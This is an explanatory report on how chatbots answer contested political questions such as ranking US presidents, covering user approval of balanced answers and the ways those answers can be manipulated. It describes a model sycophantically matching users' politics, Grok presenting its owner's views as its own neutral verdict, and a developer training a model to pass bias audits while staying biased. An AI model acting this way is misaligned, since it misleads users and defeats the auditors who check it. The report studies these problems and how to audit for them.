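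| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Agreement with the statement "I can trust this AI" followed much the same pattern, though it was lower overall.

A balanced answer costs a model little with people who would have liked a one-sided answer, and gains it a lot with everyone else. If p is the share of the audience on the conservative side, the conservative argument wins more approval than the balanced answer only when

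0.74p + 0.48(1 − p) > 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 78%. The threshold for the liberal argument is the same. A popular chatbot's audience is rarely that lopsided on a contested question.

By the figures in the same table, however, a model that guessed each user's politics and argued for their side would average about 0.75, better than any balanced answer. A developer who trained a model on approval alone would therefore risk making it sycophantic.

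Hall is more optimistic and concludes that Americans don't want AI to echo their views. When his group repeated its study in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. But people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers were one-sided, so their result is better evidence on this point.

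Balanced answers also do badly on some subjects. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of giving the opposing view any space. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone could say the same about Indian removal and be right, so such a complaint doesn't show whether balance was a mistake.

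### Hedges, warnings and refusals

Adding a warning that the model could be wrong can lower trust without making people more careful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of AI health information reduced trust on every measure, but people stayed just as confident in their decisions about when to rely on it. Similarly, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels on a chatbot that flatters people about their personal conflicts changed what they thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on them.

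Where a hedge appears also affects how people use an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they got better at catching its errors. Marking the whole answer as uncertain made them less confident in their own final answers. When the relationships asserted in an answer were marked, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they thought the model had already done the checking.

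These experiments didn't involve presidents, but they are evidence against ending every answer with "historians may disagree". A specific qualification, such as "the panel's few Republicans scored Buchanan lower", gives the user something to check, though no one has tested whether people respond to it better.

Researchers have paid much less attention to refusals. A refusal can't favor either party's argument, so it might do well on a measure of slant without helping the user. Stray and colleagues use this point to argue for measuring approval instead. In their study, participants who liked the one-sided answers often praised them in written comments for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing. That suggests refusals would be unpopular, but no participant rated a refusal against a balanced answer to the same question.

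### Two users, three answers

The table shows how each kind of answer is likely to affect the trust of two hypothetical users who ask who the worst president was. One shares the values of most presidential scholars and the other doesn't. In both cases, the model's own judgment matches the scholars' ranking. "Experiment" means that someone has tested a close equivalent, though never with presidential rankings.

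| Answer | Shares the scholars' values | Doesn't share them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Believes the report; trust changes little (inference from experiments on scientific facts) | Probably believes the report, but may trust the scholars less (inference) |
| Own judgment | Trust rises slightly or not at all (experiment, with a journal) | Trust falls, perhaps sharply (experiment, with a journal; smaller studies with chatbots) |
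| Mapping disagreement | Slightly less approval than for an answer on her side (experiment, on policy disputes) | Much more approval than for an answer on the scholars' side (experiment, on policy disputes) |

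## How each way of answering can be manipulated

The more users trust a model's answers, the more someone can gain by manipulating those answers. An answer about who was the worst president depends on the scholars who fill in a survey, the websites a model reads, the company that trains it, the officials who can pressure that company, and the user who words the question. People have tried to manipulate expert rankings or AI answers at each of these points.

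### Rigging the panel

A university that climbs a ranking can attract students and money, whereas nobody gains much when Millard Fillmore moves up a ranking of US presidents. In 2013 the president of University College Cork, in Ireland, asked his staff to encourage academics they knew elsewhere to sign up for a reputation survey. QS, the company that runs the survey, doesn't let respondents vote for their own university, so the college needed outsiders. QS also forbids universities to solicit particular answers or coach respondents. Times Higher Education, which publishes a rival ranking, chooses its respondents and doesn't accept volunteers.

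A respondent can also give competitors low ratings. In 2009 Catherine Watt, a Clemson University administrator, told a conference that Clemson's leaders rated other universities below average in the *U.S. News & World Report* survey. Clemson denied any unethical conduct. Two universities could instead agree to rate each other highly. This would be hard to spot from single votes, since each could be sincere, but an organizer could look for pairs that rate each other much higher than other respondents rate either one.

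Nobody has reported an attack like this on a presidential survey, though it wouldn't take many people. In 2024, 181 scholars scored Donald Trump, and his average was 5.79 points below James Buchanan's. Suppose that k newcomers had joined the panel and given Trump 100 and Buchanan 0. If about 181 people had also scored Buchanan, Trump would have passed him once

100k > 181 × 5.79

which takes 11 people. An organizer could guard against this by dropping the most extreme scores or using the median. But some scholars on the panel may sincerely think very highly of Trump, and these methods would reduce their influence along with that of the plotters.

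A model that reports a rigged survey will pass on the rigged result, however carefully it words the report, but the user at least learns which survey to investigate. A model that gives its own judgment may have absorbed the same result from news stories without being able to identify that influence.

### Planting sources

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network about a third of the time. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It published millions of articles a year but had few human readers, so NewsGuard and others concluded that the articles were meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

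Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found little evidence of such manipulation. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. They thought the chatbots cited these sites mainly where reliable outlets had published little. This conflicts less with NewsGuard's result than it seems to, because NewsGuard tested claims that the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated someone trying to produce propaganda. Its figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

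If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the question about the worst president is hard to attack this way, because thousands of reliable pages already discuss it. The mayor with only one biographer is a much easier target. A few dozen articles calling her corrupt could make up most of what a model finds.

Fake experts may be more effective than fake articles. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign that ran a front research center in Latin America, The Record reported. The center's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them. A model that prefers research institutes to anonymous websites would have had a reason to cite the center.

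A front like that could easily publish a "survey of 150 historians", so a model should be suspicious of a panel whose members nobody can identify. C-SPAN publishes the names of its participants, and it would be difficult to invent 142 historians with convincing careers. If a model instead maps the disagreement, a planted institute gains a good deal by having its view listed as one of the main positions, even if it doesn't win the argument.

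### Grok and its owner

A developer can change a model's answers more directly than any outsider can. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with its chatbot Grok three times in 2025. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covers the first two incidents. In the first, early in the year, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. xAI admitted that someone had changed Grok's *system prompt* (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) to protect both men, and blamed a former OpenAI employee.

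On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. According to its statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The next day Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. If so, an instruction meant to weaken Grok's deference on one subject also weakened its deference to historians on a question of fact where they are right.

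People noticed the change to Grok within hours because it was clumsy. A change that made its answers slightly more favorable to one president, and only when someone asked about him, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI responded by publishing its system prompts, promising stricter reviews of changes and setting up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Published prompts show only part of what shapes an answer, though. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The company may have retrained the model or adjusted it in some other way.

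The third episode began in July with the release of Grok 4. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer to "Who do you support" in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok also looked up his opinions when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

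The system prompt included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides, but none to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" and said that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

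Grok had presented Musk's opinion as its own judgment. Users found out only because Grok displayed its searches. If it had learned his views in training instead of looking them up, users would have seen the same one-word answer with no sign of its source.

Willison then changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support". Grok ignored the request for one word and produced a table with a column of arguments for each side. Another column, headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", favored Israel in all four rows. Whether or not that column was right, its heading presented Grok's own verdict as a neutral summary of the disagreement.

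### The Missouri letters

The best-documented attempt by a government to change how chatbots rank presidents began with a test by the campaign group MRC Free Speech America. On June 23, 2025, the group asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

The group regarded last place as a sign of bias. It pointed out that Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords and had Jewish grandchildren. The chatbots that ranked him last gave other reasons. ChatGPT said he had equivocated over far-right violence, and Gemini cited his remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 rally in Charlottesville. DeepSeek mentioned the same remark but credited him with taking a hard line against extremism. Meta AI gave the odd reason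 that he had gone too far in threatening Harvard over antisemitism.

When a reporter repeated the question for JTA's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*, ChatGPT gave further reasons, citing Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal.

These facts are compatible because people who judge presidents by their support for Israel will tend to rank Trump high, while those who judge them by how they speak about Jews at home may rank him last. The prompt doesn't specify whether the best president is the one who fought antisemitism hardest or the one who showed the least of it. This is a contested judgment, and the chatbots had to choose a standard before they could rank anyone.

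On July 9, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey sent letters about the test to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, calls the prompt a "straightforward historical question". It accuses four chatbots, including Copilot, of "deeply misleading answers", but lists only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last.

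The Missouri Attorney General's office (2025) was less careful in its letter to Microsoft. It counted Copilot among the three chatbots that rated Trump "dead last", and also wrote that one chatbot had refused to answer, apparently without noticing that this was Copilot. The office therefore asked Microsoft for all its records on why Copilot had produced the ranking, even though Copilot had refused to give one.

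In the letters, Bailey's office also asked whether the companies had ever designed their algorithms to disfavor people over their politics, whether they believed the algorithms did so in practice, and what documents they had about suppressing particular inputs. The office suggested that biased answers might break Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and cause the companies to lose a federal immunity for hosting other people's content. The letters requested voluntary responses, as Kelley Drye explains in *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, although the press release calls them formal demands.

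Critics thought Missouri's legal case against AI companies was hopeless. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, argues that there is no objective answer to who was the "best president" on anything, because the answer depends on a person's values. She adds that companies don't have to be neutral to receive federal immunity for content that other people create. That immunity may not cover a chatbot's own answers, but a company doesn't need it for an opinion that breaks no law.

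Two legal scholars interviewed for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* also saw a constitutional problem. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York regulator could not use her power over insurers to punish a gun-rights group for its speech. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago applied the same reasoning to Missouri, saying Bailey could enforce consumer protection law but could not use the threat of enforcement to change how a chatbot ranks Trump. Bailey had earlier accused the Biden administration of pressuring social networks to remove posts, in a case the Supreme Court dismissed because the plaintiffs couldn't show they had been harmed.

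No lawsuit followed, according to *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, an article by the free-speech organization FIRE. Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* lists no step after the letters. Bailey left office in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Announces Catherine L. Hanaway as Missouri's Next Attorney General*.

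The letters could still have worked without a lawsuit. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies find it easier to appease officials than to resist them. Officials can also publish embarrassing internal messages they obtain through such requests. FIRE has "no doubt" that the letter put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, but gives no evidence that OpenAI did so. Nobody seems to have checked whether the four chatbots ranked Trump differently afterward, though checking would have been fairly easy.

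A chatbot that reports who said what is harder to accuse of deception. Bailey could dispute a model's claim that Trump was the worst, but to dispute a report that a Jewish group had criticized Trump, he would have had to show that the group hadn't. A map would probably also have been safer than a ranking, though Bailey's office treated Trump's support for Israel as settling the matter and might have objected to any answer that gave weight to anything else.

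### Federal rules on neutral AI

Two weeks after the Missouri letters, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on AI models that the federal government buys. It requires the models to be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

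A dated report of the 2024 survey would easily satisfy the first principle. It is less clear what the second principle means for a model's own judgment, because someone who asks who the worst president was has prompted a judgment but hasn't asked for a partisan one.

Vendors can comply with the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This is sensible for contested questions because officials don't have to decide which verdict on Andrew Jackson is neutral. But the order itself isn't neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and includes the concept of systemic racism under that heading. An official could use this wording against a model that gave equal justice a prominent place in an answer about Jackson, even though equal justice is one of the main standards that historians disagree about.

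The White House budget office issued instructions for agencies that December. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeat the neutrality principle but leave out the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies must request basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also request an explanation of how the system prompt handles questions "subject to individual interpretation", the results of tests that pair prompts on political topics, and features that make a model cite its sources. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the instructions expire after two years unless the office extends them.

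Much of this evidence comes from the companies selling the models. Hickok (2026) criticizes the instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The rules changed again in 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly dropped the phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

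The new clause gives officials more discretion in one respect. The government may test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. Companies can't prepare for a test of unnamed factors, so a cautious company might avoid answers that could annoy the administration in power.

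The Pentagon stayed closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that gives purchasing staff templates for enforcing the two principles and treats compliance as mandatory.

None of these rules applies to the chatbots the public uses. They could still affect those chatbots if a company decides that training separate models for the government and the public is too much trouble. A later administration could also keep the rules but change their list of dogmas.

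### The user's question

Users can manipulate a model too, then publish its answer as what "the AI" thinks. More people may now take such answers seriously. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that millions of Americans were using chatbots for election information before the November midterms, and that chatbots were recommending candidates and making factual errors about voting.

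The simplest trick is to rule out every answer except a verdict. MRC's prompt required a ranking, and Willison's allowed a single word. Another trick is to keep asking. If a model gives the wanted verdict with probability p each time, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a particular answer 10% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it at least once. If they post only that answer, they quote the model accurately but misrepresent how it usually responds. Grok's answers varied in this way. When another user sent it the same request for a one-word answer about Israel and Palestine, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

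A loaded question can also exploit sycophancy by showing which verdict the user wants. Reports are less vulnerable to this, because the user's tone doesn't change Trump's average score. But a user who asks "Which survey ranked Buchanan last?" can post the true answer as proof that historians consider Buchanan the worst. A user can also crop a map to the one row she likes. Putting the date, the panel and the main qualification in the same sentence as the verdict makes selective quotation harder.

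### How persuasive models can be

If someone tilts a model's answers, users' views could shift substantially. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in three countries. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about ten points. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

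*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made much less difference. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

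The most effective tactic was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but it made those claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combination were inaccurate. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones, so these results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

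These models had instructions to persuade, and participants talked with them for several rounds, so a single answer about Buchanan would have a much smaller effect. The models were also weaker than today's. Still, the results are a reason for caution about reports and maps, which consist mostly of facts. A user who reads an openly stated opinion at least knows that somebody is arguing with her. A one-sided selection of facts might persuade her more, though nobody has compared the two on presidential rankings.

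### What an auditor could find

Suppose a developer secretly wanted its model to favor a particular president. Having the model misreport a survey would be the riskiest method, because anyone could compare its answer with the survey. Having it report only favorable surveys would be safer, but a critic could still find the others and ask why the model never mentions them.

A map is easier to bias. The earlier table on Jackson listed five standards, and he was a great or nearly great president by two of them. If a model left out the row on equal justice, Jackson would look far better, and every remaining sentence would still be true. A user would notice the omission only if they knew that the missing standard mattered. Jackson's critics would know, so a developer can ask people on each side of a dispute whether the map includes their best argument.

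A model's own judgment is the hardest of the three to audit. In the earlier example of two invented presidents, raising the weight on crisis leadership from a third to two-fifths reversed the verdict. A developer could make that change in training without adding any false claims, then tell critics of the new verdict that reasonable people weigh things differently. Making the model state its weights would help, but the stated weights might not be the ones that produced the answer.

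### Defenses and their limits

A published rule for choosing surveys stops a developer from picking the one it likes, but also lets outsiders see what to attack. If the rule is to use the latest survey, anyone with enough money can run a new one. Averaging several surveys helps somewhat. In the five surveys from 2018 to 2024, Trump ranked above about 3% of the other presidents on average. A sixth survey that put him first would raise that to 19%. The median would work much better, since it would stay between 4% and 5%, and an attacker would have to plant several surveys to change it much. But it would also be slower to reflect a real change in scholars' opinions, such as their changed view of Ulysses Grant.

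When a model names its sources, users can check them, but few will, and a front institute has a name and a website like any other. The model can do some of the checking itself by looking at who funds an institute, who belongs to its panel and whether independent scholars cite it.

Repeatable tests are the best defense against hidden changes by a developer, or by a company giving in to a government. An auditor can ask the same questions every week, keep the answers and look for sudden shifts. She can also run the party-swap test suggested earlier, but one answer to each version proves very little. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harsh verdicts in the two versions, and each version runs n times, the standard error of the difference is at most

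√(0.5 / n)

She needs about 200 runs of each version to detect a gap of ten percentage points at two standard errors. MRC's researchers published one ranking per chatbot, which showed what a chatbot could produce but not what it usually produced.

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass the test while leaving its other answers biased. The auditor should therefore keep some questions secret, but then the public has to trust the auditor. Even a fair test can detect only the kinds of bias that its designers thought to look for.

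Warning users about bias doesn't help them tell a manipulated answer from a sound one. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning made ChatGPT less persuasive when it defended what most economists believe. People who want to discredit an accurate answer can also issue warnings.

Pressure from officials needs a different remedy. FIRE supports a bill that would make federal officials disclose what they tell companies about moderating content, including chatbots' answers, and it wants states to pass similar laws. Disclosure would expose private requests, but it would have added little in Missouri, where Bailey announced his letters in a press release.
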